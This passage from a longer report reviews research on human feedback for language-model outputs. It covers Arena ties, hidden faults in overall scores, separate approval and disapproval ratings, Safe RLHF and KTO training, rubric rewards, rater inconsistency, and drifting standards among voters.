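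Tang and colleagues questioned whether ties show that two models are close. They ran four rating systems through about 160,000 Arena votes in chronological order, predicting each vote from the current ratings and then updating them. Skipping the updates after ties improved the predictions for 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and dataset. Each system's average relative gain was between 0.5% and 3.0%. In one of the larger improvements, accuracy rose from 43.94% to 45.03%. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from ignoring ties specifically.

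A language model then labeled 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were about 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will probably both get it right, so the draw reveals very little about either.

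However, Tang and colleagues gave every draw the same value and did not analyse "both are bad" votes separately. Draws made up 30% to 40% of their data, which is close to the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes in the older log, so their draws probably include both. Two correct answers to an easy question and two failures on a hard one would then both count as draws. The link with easy questions might be stronger for ordinary ties, and "both are bad" votes might show the opposite pattern.

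### Faults that an overall score can hide

Combining good and bad qualities in one score does more harm when raters don't give each fault the weight developers want. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of people checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

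The paid raters may have missed some of those errors. In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either confidently or cautiously, and the researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers. The raters missed more factual errors when the writing was confident. More assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68.

A separate disapproval rating could help when a rater notices an error but lets other qualities outweigh it, though not when the rater misses the error. A rater who doesn't know the permit rule would give Answer A high approval and low disapproval, and the disapproval rating would only make her misplaced confidence look more precise.

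People may not judge qualities independently even when asked about each one separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people an answer written for a different prompt. Although irrelevance doesn't make an answer's statements false, people marked these answers as containing more factual errors, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their judgement of the details.

This might also explain a finding that seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues' result. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people's ratings of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their own ratings of its overall quality. Those raters may have given accuracy great weight, or formed one general opinion and used it for both questions. Hosking and colleagues avoided the second possibility by having different people judge the errors and the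 quality.

More recent evidence still suggests that presentation strongly influences single verdicts. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and Aji, which found that a single rating gives too much weight to fluent style compared with factual correctness and proposed using several ratings instead. On Scale AI's Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time.

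A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may contain more of what people want. Scale AI adjusts its rankings for length, formatting and loading time, which software can measure. It could not adjust for an error about driving permits unless someone had first identified the error.

The rating format can also change which qualities count. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers and also had people choose between the same answers in pairs. They checked whether the higher-rated answer was the one people chose. The two methods gave the same result in only 41% of 500 comparisons.

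Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45% of the comparisons, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, and ties happen easily on a seven-point scale. In 14%, the two methods produced opposite winners. Some of these reversals probably reflect ordinary differences between people, since a fourth person's choice matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time.

One reversal closely resembles the car-rental example. In a direct comparison, people preferred an answer packed with information and found the other dull. When people rated the answers individually, the packed answer lost points for being too dense and not following the instructions, while the dull one got an average score. Bansal and colleagues present this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen, but it suggests that the way a rater combines approval and disapproval can change with the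 format. Raters seem to have focused on what the dull answer lacked when comparing the two, and on what was wrong with the packed one when rating each individually.

### One torn rater or two opposed groups

An average score near the middle can hide disagreement between people as well as ambivalence within each person. Separate ratings do not solve this if a company averages them across raters. If half the raters give an answer 8 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and the other half give it 0 and 8, the averages are 4 and 4, the same as if every rater had given it 4 for both. Each rater's two ratings also add up to 8 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an analyst has to look at the lower of each person's two ratings, which is 0 if the raters are divided and 4 if they all have mixed feelings.

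People often disagree about which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had compared or rated the same pairs of answers. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They studied a sample of these disagreements by hand and found that the most frequent cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the cases from one dataset and 44% from the other. Formatting, personal taste and vague prompts were also common causes.

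Developers usually treat disagreement among raters as noise and train reward models on the majority's choice. The resulting models predicted a clear winner even when raters had disagreed, scoring the two answers about as far apart as when raters had agreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single value. A wide range shows that people are likely to differ about an answer, but not that any one person has mixed feelings about it.

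AI answers to political questions are a clear example of how an average can hide a split in opinion. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to judge AI answers about 20 controversial issues. Participants gave their own position on an issue, read an answer, and said how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these replies to scores from 0 to 1.

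| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Grok, no side specified | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |

The first two kinds of answer have almost identical midpoints, but only one divides the public. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that gets similar approval from both sides and can't be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less. A company that looked only at the overall average could not apply this definition.

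The table shows that groups disagreed, but not how each person felt, because a neutral reply could mean either ambivalence or indifference. The survey invited people to explain what they liked and disliked, and some of their comments suggest that ambivalence is possible, but the approval scores cannot show how common it was.

The same survey gives a reason to doubt that asking more questions would help. Participants rated seven statements, including whether the answer was fair or biased and whether they trusted the model. The ratings correlated strongly, and the researchers concluded that the statements about the response captured a single underlying attitude. None of the statements asked people to judge what they disliked while ignoring what they liked, so the survey didn't directly test separate approval and disapproval ratings.

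### When one number is enough

Many uses of feedback require only a ranking. A company choosing which of two answers to show a user needs to know only which one people prefer overall, not the mix of reactions behind that preference. The same is true of a leaderboard that orders models by popularity. If raters already balance good and bad the way the company wants, asking them for two ratings takes more time and adds another source of error.

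Even the question of whether an answer is good enough does not require two ratings. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an option to reject every answer and use it to train the reward model, instead of discarding those responses. They give rejection a score of 0. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more often raters choose it than reject everything:

score = log(probability of choosing the answer / probability of rejecting all)

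If raters choose one answer 60% of the time, another 10%, and reject both 30%, the scores are log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, and log(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. The first answer is acceptable on balance and the second is not. The option to reject both sets one threshold for each prompt, and subtracting it from every answer's score doesn't change their order.

A threshold for acceptable answers is useful when a system generates many answers and shows the one that the reward model scores highest. For a hard prompt, even that answer may be unacceptable. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as the system went from generating one answer to generating 32. Refusing to show any answer below the threshold cut these failures by 70% in a test based on the sentiment of film reviews, although the reward model still gave each answer only one score.

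A rejection option therefore recovers information about how good an answer is overall, which a choice between answers loses, but it doesn't recover the mix of good and bad. Answers A and B could both score exactly 0 even if their mixes differ. That score may be all a company needs to decide whether to show them to a user.

The argument for a single number is weaker when the company may later want to weigh approval and disapproval differently. A brainstorming app might tolerate errors in exchange for good ideas, while a medical advice app should penalize them heavily. With separate ratings, the company could recalculate the overall impression using a different *w*, but if it had only the original choices, it would have to collect new judgements or guess how the raters had weighed the two reactions.

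A single score also gives developers little help with revision. Answers A and B have the same net score, but A needs a correction and B needs more content. Separate ratings would help a developer see that difference, though a short comment such as "wrong about the permit" would be far more useful. Separate ratings are better mainly when there are too many answers to read every comment, or when raters won't write comments.

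## AI feedback systems that record good and bad separately

Several AI developers already collect both positive and negative feedback on the same output. Their systems differ in what raters record, how much of it is used for training, and whether an output can score high for both approval and disapproval, as Answer A should.

### Helpfulness and harm

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, published in 2022, was an early attempt to collect two kinds of judgement, each from a separate set of conversations. In some conversations, paid workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and marked the worse of two answers.

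The judgements of harm were also purely relative. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful. They judged 43.7% of these answers to be harmful, and preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing a row of symbols. The remaining 11.8% were proper refusals or useful explanations of why the request was a problem.

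In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers label each answer individually, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

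The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model to score helpfulness, using the usual Bradley–Terry formula. They also trained a cost model to score harm, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the researchers used the safety labels to create one. They added a term to the cost model's training that pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, as if workers had compared every answer with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Arena's "both are bad" button also marks an absolute level, but of overall quality rather than harm.

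The language model's training then had a goal and a limit:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ 0

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to apply the limit to every answer, but that is hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead and added a margin to adjust how strict the limit is. They enforced it with the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable size. The model is trained to maximise reward − λ × cost. The training system raises λ when the average cost is too high, so that harm counts for more, and lowers it when the answers are safe enough, so that helpfulness counts for relatively more.

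They tried this on Alpaca-7B, a small model that was weak even by 2023 standards. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. For comparison, they trained models with λ fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one quality but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjustable penalty.

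### Two attributes are not two reactions

Separating the questions also helped the workers agree. They agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when giving a single overall preference, but 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety. These gains are larger than they look, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time. Overall preferences were 23% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 38% for helpfulness and 33% for safety. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work also accepted at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

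This is good evidence for asking narrower questions, but it has little bearing on whether liking and disliking are separable. Helpfulness and harm are attributes of an answer, and each can be rated from better to worse. Liking and disliking differ in valence, the direction of a person's reaction. Two diners might agree more about a meal's flavour and price than about whether it was good overall, without either having mixed feelings about it.

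A worker can also rank an answer high on both attributes without feeling both approval and disapproval. She might rank the reply about serial killers as more helpful because she sees that it is thorough, yet approve of nothing in it.

The car-rental answers show the opposite problem. Neither is likely to fall into one of the 14 categories of harm, so both would probably count as safe. The permit error then lowers Answer A in the helpfulness ranking, while the advice on traffic zones raises it. Because the ranking combines both reactions, it doesn't record the rater's ambivalence any more than an ordinary preference does.

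### One label with two weights

Developers can also treat good and bad examples differently in training while collecting only one verdict on each. The method in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can supply. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found in experiments with gambles that the typical person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. This greater sensitivity to losses resembles the negativity bias in the evaluative space model.

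KTO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly. Let *r* measure how much more likely the model has become to write a given answer since training began (the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one), and let *z* be a reference level that reflects how far the model has changed overall. Each answer then has a value:

desirable answer: λ_D × σ(β(*r* − *z*))

undesirable answer: λ_U × σ(β(*z* − *r*))

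Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training adjusts the model to increase these values, which makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of example matters.

The weights are mostly useful when one kind of feedback is scarce. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the desirable ones 10 to 15 times as heavily. In one experiment they discarded 90% of the desirable examples, raised the weight of the rest to 13.33, and still got better results than with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs. After correcting for the unequal numbers, giving slightly more weight to desirable examples worked best on most benchmarks, which is the reverse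 of human loss aversion. They suggest that undesirable examples might need more weight for a task like preventing toxic output.

KTO cannot represent a rater's mixed feelings about an answer. Suppose a developer let her apply both labels to Answer A. If the weights are equal, the two values always add up to the same total, because σ(*x*) + σ(−*x*) = 1. Changing Answer A's probability would not change that total, so training would push the probability neither up nor down. Her two labels would have the same effect as if she had been indifferent and given no label.

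Most public datasets record which of two answers was preferred, so Ethayarajh and colleagues had to convert them by labelling the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They admit this is naive, because an excellent answer is labelled undesirable if it lost to a better one, and a dreadful answer is labelled desirable if it beat a worse one. Yet KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. Anyone proposing to collect richer feedback has to account for how well these crude labels worked.

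### Keeping two tallies and subtracting

Some automatic evaluation systems tally good and bad separately. SPUR, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how satisfied a user was with a chatbot from the text of their conversation. It uses labelled examples to build separate lists of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and a language model checks new conversations against both lists. A user who thanks the chatbot for one reply and complains about the next could score high on both.

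Researchers use the results differently. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), which examines how a mismatch in expertise affects conversations with AI, subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score to get a number from −100 to 100. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) tests a SPUR-style prompt that has a model list the matching signs from both lists, then choose either "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" and state its confidence. The listed signs can show a mixed reaction that the final choice leaves out. In both cases, the model also guesses the user's reaction from what they typed, so it has little evidence if someone is annoyed by an answer and closes the window.

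HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, uses a detailed checklist for each conversation instead of general signs. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench contains 48,562 criteria, covering qualities such as accuracy and communication, and that a model checks whether an answer meets each one. Meeting a criterion for good content adds points to the answer's score, and meeting one for bad content subtracts them.

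Developers also use checklists of this kind as a reward in training. The formula in *MetaRubric* (2026) amounts to

score = (points earned − points deducted) / maximum points available

A checklist for the car-rental question might have 10 points available. Answer A could earn 8 for tolls, fuel, insurance and traffic zones and lose 8 for the permit error. Answer B could earn 2 for mentioning the permit and lose 2 for leaving out nearly everything else. Both would score 0. A developer who kept the grader's item-by-item record could still see how the answers differ. But that record would show which features the answers have and how the checklist's writers valued them, not how any user reacted.

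### Highlighting what raters like and dislike

The existing design closest to rating approval and disapproval separately comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Four annotators read pairs of long answers from a small Llama model, highlighted passages they liked in green and passages they disliked in red, and ticked reasons such as "It states a useful fact" or "It's too wordy". The instructions encouraged them to mark the same words in both colours if, for instance, they liked the content but not the style. They also ticked reasons for liking or disliking each answer as a whole, then chose the better of the two.

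An annotator could therefore record both praise and criticism of one answer, or of one sentence. But highlights don't record how much each point matters. An annotator might highlight four useful passages in Answer A and one in red for the permit error, and the colours would not show that the error mattered as much to her as the four useful passages together.

Across 277 answers, annotators marked 145 passages they liked and 1,303 they disliked. This nine-to-one ratio doesn't measure how much more they disliked the answers than liked them. The prompts were deliberately hard, the model was weak, and people may see no need to highlight a sentence that is merely adequate. The instructions also didn't ask annotators to mark every good or bad point. Different annotators almost never marked the same passages for the same reasons, although they agreed moderately well about which answer was better.

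The training used the criticism much more than the praise. The Llama model received all the highlights and then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a training pair, with the revised version marked as preferred. Based on people's comparisons of the results, the model trained this way would beat one trained on ordinary choices about 73% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 51% to 81%. Most of that advantage remained when the researchers used the same number of pairs for both. They did not test whether the liked passages contributed anything, and suggest that future annotators might skip marking them.

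Asking raters more questions may add little time. Raters took an average of 455 seconds per pair to highlight both answers, give reasons and choose a winner, compared with 419 seconds to only choose a winner. They presumably spent most of that time reading the answers, which they have to do anyway. Two extra ratings would add proportionally more time when the answers are short.

Other projects collect some of the same information through written comments or selected phrases. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 annotators wrote comments of two to ten sentences on AI responses, and other people then used the comments to edit the responses. Each comment had to begin by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. An annotator could describe what was good and bad about Answer A, but only after choosing an overall rating such as "partially helpful". *Text2Grad*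 (2025) uses GPT-4o instead of human annotators. For each summary of a post, the model picks out up to two phrases that greatly improve the summary and up to two that noticeably harm it.

### Four ways to use two ratings

If a company collected approval and disapproval ratings, it would have to decide how to use them. The table shows four options for the car-rental answers, with each answer's approval and disapproval ratings in brackets. The limits of 4 and 5 are arbitrary.

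| Use | Rule | Answer A (8, 8) | Answer B (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | Score = approval − disapproval | 0 | 0 |
| Constrain | Maximise average approval while average disapproval is at most 4 | Up to a third of replies | The remaining replies |
| Reject | Discard any answer with disapproval above 5 | Discarded | Kept |
| Review | Send an answer to a person if both ratings are above 5 | Reviewed | Not reviewed |

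Subtraction is the simplest option, but it gives the training system no reason to favour either answer.

The constraint works like the one in Safe RLHF, with disapproval in place of harm. Suppose a model can write only answers like A or answers like B, and writes answers like A a fraction *p* of the time. Its average approval and average disapproval are then both 2 + 6*p*. To maximise approval, it should write answers like A as often as the disapproval limit of 4 allows, which is one third of the time.

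The adjustable penalty would push the model toward the same mixture. If disapproval is measured relative to the limit of 4, Answer A scores 8 − 4λ and Answer B scores 2 + 2λ. While λ is below 1, A scores higher, so the model writes it too often, average disapproval exceeds the limit and λ rises. Once λ passes 1, B scores higher and the process reverses. In the end, a third of users would still get the wrong advice about permits, because the dull answers given to everyone else keep average disapproval at the limit. A limit on average disapproval is therefore better suited to small annoyances than to serious errors.

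Rejection applies the limit to each answer separately. Several recent training systems use a similar rule for checklists. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed "pitfall" cancels the credit an answer has earned elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains the advantage over subtraction, which is that a model can offset a deduction, but not a veto, by adding more good material. In that system, an error such as delaying urgent care cancels the credit for one part of the evaluation. The scores for the parts are still added together, so a model can partly compensate by doing well on the others.

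These vetoes depend on rules that someone wrote beforehand. A limit on disapproval would leave the decision to raters, who could object to a fault that nobody had foreseen. But a single irritable rater could also veto a good answer. And rejecting Answer A leaves only Answer B, which isn't much help to someone planning a trip.

Sending Answer A for review might produce the best result, since a reviewer could correct one sentence about permits and keep a page of useful advice. This option also uses ambivalence most directly. A company that subtracts disapproval from approval could use a single score instead, and one that constrains or rejects answers could collect approval ratings from one group of people and disapproval ratings from another. To find answers that leave individual people torn, however, a company needs both ratings from the same person. Review also takes time, much of which would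 be wasted if most of the apparently mixed reactions came from people misreading the scales.

### No direct test so far

It is unknown whether any of this would work with real raters. Searches of AI preprints found no study in which people rated their approval and disapproval of a language model's answer separately, then rated the same answer again later. Such a study may exist in a psychology or marketing journal, since researchers in those fields have used separate ratings for much longer.

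Existing studies each have part of the design. Stapels and Eyssel used the right kind of ratings, but collected them only once and for the words "robot" and "stapler". CH-Wang and colleagues recorded likes and dislikes of actual AI answers, but did not measure how strong they were or test whether annotators would mark the same things a month later. Stray and colleagues asked people about both approval and bias, but also only once, and bias is only one possible reason to dislike an answer.

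Ghafouri and colleagues examined repeated ratings of AI responses, but on a single scale. One annotator gave the same response, about whether AI should agree with political statements, a score of 63 the first time and 85 the second. The researchers consider the gap consistent with genuine ambivalence, but it is also consistent with a change of mood or a more generous standard the second time. Rating approval and disapproval separately on each occasion would help to distinguish these explanations, because a torn rater should report strong approval and strong disapproval both times, even if the balance between them had shifted.

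## How stable raters' judgements of AI outputs are

A rater who gives the same answer two different scores may have mixed feelings about it, or may have no real opinion. Political scientists have debated these explanations since the 1960s, when surveys began to show how often people change their answers to the same question.

### No opinion, or several at once

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to their answers in later interviews. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, summarize his explanation that people invent an opinion, in effect choosing an option at random, because they think the interviewer expects one and that opinionated people get more respect.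 Achen replied in 1975 that most of the error came from the questions rather than the respondents.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people are internally conflicted about most political issues and answer survey questions from whatever ideas come to mind at the time. When researchers invited people to talk through standard policy questions, people regularly raised points on both sides. Psychologists call a preference that someone forms while answering, from whatever comes to mind, a "constructed preference". If Zaller and Feldman are right, ambivalence can make a person's answers change even when their underlying opinions stay the same.

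Suppose a rater scores Answer A, the car-rental answer with the permit error, based on three thoughts that happen to come to mind. Her score is the percentage of those thoughts that are favourable, so it can be 0, 33, 67 or 100. The table compares three invented raters who each score the answer twice.

| Rater | Same score both times | Scores on opposite sides of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Torn: half of her thoughts are good | 31% | 50% |
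| Favorable: nine in ten of her thoughts are good | 59% | 5% |
| No opinion: picks one of the four scores at random | 25% | 50% |

On a single scale, a rater who is torn about an output is almost as erratic as one who has no opinion, and it would take a great many repeated ratings to tell them apart. Separate ratings of approval and disapproval should require far fewer, because the torn rater should report strong approval and strong disapproval each time, while the rater with no opinion would give scattered answers to both questions.

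Even people with clear opinions can be somewhat inconsistent. Alwin and Krosnick cite an older theory that an attitude covers a region of the scale instead of a single point. Someone who thinks any score from 60 to 80 would be fair might choose 62 one day and 78 the next.

A passing thought can also affect more than one answer. In *Do Surveys Provide Representative or Whimsical Assessments of the Economy*, Palmer and Duch consider Zaller and Feldman's theory potentially troubling for research that links people's views of the economy to their political answers. Approval and disapproval ratings could have the same problem if a rater gives both within a minute. Whatever she noticed last would influence both, and they might look more like opposites than if she gave them on different days.

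### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, participants scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

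| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that typical annotators are routinely inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of this inconsistency.

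However, many of these pairs deserved different scores. The software matched PRISM's prompts but not the answers to them, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the rest, the annotator may have liked one answer more than the other. An appendix reports a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. That set probably has the same problem on a larger scale, since PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening message.

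In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its students. Under a stricter definition that allowed for such differences, only 78 of the 673 comparisons (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent.

The other 281 comparisons tested the effect of wording, using three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of comparisons for harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, 22% for questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator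 gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But annotators as a group rated one version of the reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the other, so some may have seen a real difference between them.

The clearest cases are 44 pairs of ratings from PRISM in which the same person scored identical answers from the same model to identical prompts. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories.

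| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

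These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers kept only pairs with scores at least 15 points apart, and did not report how many identical answers received similar scores. Forty-four reversals would be alarming in 50 repeats but not in 500. The cases also overlap, because the three scores for the greeting alone form three pairs.

The percentages in the table depend heavily on what the conversations were about. The researchers could not ask annotators why their scores had changed, so they judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other small talk, and seven of the eight involving factual questions. They classified none of the remaining 18 cases, which involved opinions, values or tasks such as writing, as non-attitudes. The 57% is therefore close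 to the share of cases that involved small talk or factual questions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

The greeting illustrates how hard it is to infer a non-attitude from scores alone. On PRISM's slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", a polite greeting could reasonably get 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is nothing special. Only the 10 is hard to justify. Achen would probably have attributed the inconsistency to the slider. With separate ratings, the same person could have consistently recorded indifference by reporting little approval and no disapproval each time.

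### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. If that is right, unstable ratings add noise and also make the group look more permissive than its more consistent members are.

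But this analysis measured consistency across related prompts, not across repeated ratings. The researchers grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. By this measure, someone who gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm looks very consistent, while someone who rates a worried parent's question less severely than a request for instructions looks inconsistent and also has a lower average. The link between consistency and severity could therefore come partly from how finely people distinguish between prompts.

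The simulation behind the changed verdicts drew five annotators at a time. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also changed it on 11. Some verdicts probably changed because five people are too few to settle a close case, however consistent they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model.

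Filtering out raters whose scores vary could also remove the people whose feedback is most informative. If a rater's scores vary because she is torn between an answer's merits and its faults, discarding her scores leaves the developer with ratings from people who noticed only one or the other.

### Could 87 and 54 be ambivalence?

The answer about Kanye West declined to take a position and said that judging someone's character requires looking at their statements and actions over time. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a reader could see this as balanced or as evasive, and that the score probably depended on which reading came to mind. They call this a constructed preference, but the two readings are also a reason to approve of the answer and a reason to disapprove of it. If the annotator had both reactions each time, the scores would reflect ambivalence recorded on a single scale.

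To see what else could have happened, suppose the rater's overall impression is approval minus a weight times disapproval, and the slider score is 50 plus five times that impression. Each of these invented histories gives scores within two points of the real ones.

| What happened | First time (approval, disapproval) | Second time (approval, disapproval) |
|---|---|---|
| Her feelings were mixed both times, but she weighed them differently | 9, 6 | 9, 6 |
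| She noticed the evasiveness only the second time | 8, 1 | 8, 7 |
| She lost interest in the topic | 8, 1 | 2, 1 |

In the first history, the weight on disapproval rises from 0.3 to 1.4, so the rater goes from nearly ignoring the evasiveness to caring about it more than the balance. That is a large change for someone whose reactions are the same. In the other two, the weight stays at 1, and only a closer reading or a change of mood is needed to explain the scores. Two pairs of separate approval and disapproval ratings could distinguish between the three histories, which two scores on one scale cannot do.

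Another of the 14 constructed preferences looks more like the second history. A user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on planning a cookbook instead, and scored the response 100 one time and 50 the other. The user may have liked the advice until they remembered what they had asked for. So probably only some of the cases that Ghafouri and colleagues consider constructed preferences are steady ambivalence.

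For answers with both strengths and weaknesses, they recommend asking about specific qualities separately or telling raters how to weigh them. Telling raters to put accuracy before style, for instance, would probably make scores more stable, but only because the instruction fixes the weights in advance.

### Standards that rise over time

Judgements can also change in the same direction for everyone. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. The models were either dated versions that companies had promised not to alter or models with fixed, published weights.

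For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The increase did not depend on a few unusual pairs, as the share rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024. Overall, the share for those 14 pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024. Over seven months that year, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, give or take about two points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points, but there were few votes then and only a small set of early models.

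Harder questions, which visitors might have asked as they learned what chatbots could do, seem to explain little of the trend. The records contain no text, but they include each prompt's language, length and difficulty labels. Allowing for these barely changed the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. The trend was also not only due to fussier people joining, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month when Chen and colleagues compared each voter with the same voter at an earlier time. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, even on their first recorded vote. But the records identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be a whole household or office.

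A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models was 19.4% at the beginning of the period and 20.6% at the end. The most likely explanation is that people judge each answer against what they have come to expect from AI in general, so better models raised their standards about as fast as the answers improved. Chen and colleagues note that closer scrutiny could have the same effect as higher standards, and that they cannot separate the two with their data.

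### Removing the drift

Because the change was similar across models, evaluators can use votes on some models to correct the votes on others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs that include one unchanged model rises from 15% in January to 25% in June. Over the same months, the share rises by nine points on pairs of other unchanged models. Subtracting those nine points from the first model's ten-point rise leaves one point that is specific to that model.

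Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 models that had many votes over at least four months. Before the correction, 17 of them seemed to be getting significantly worse, although none had changed. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted them. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works well on average but not perfectly for every model.

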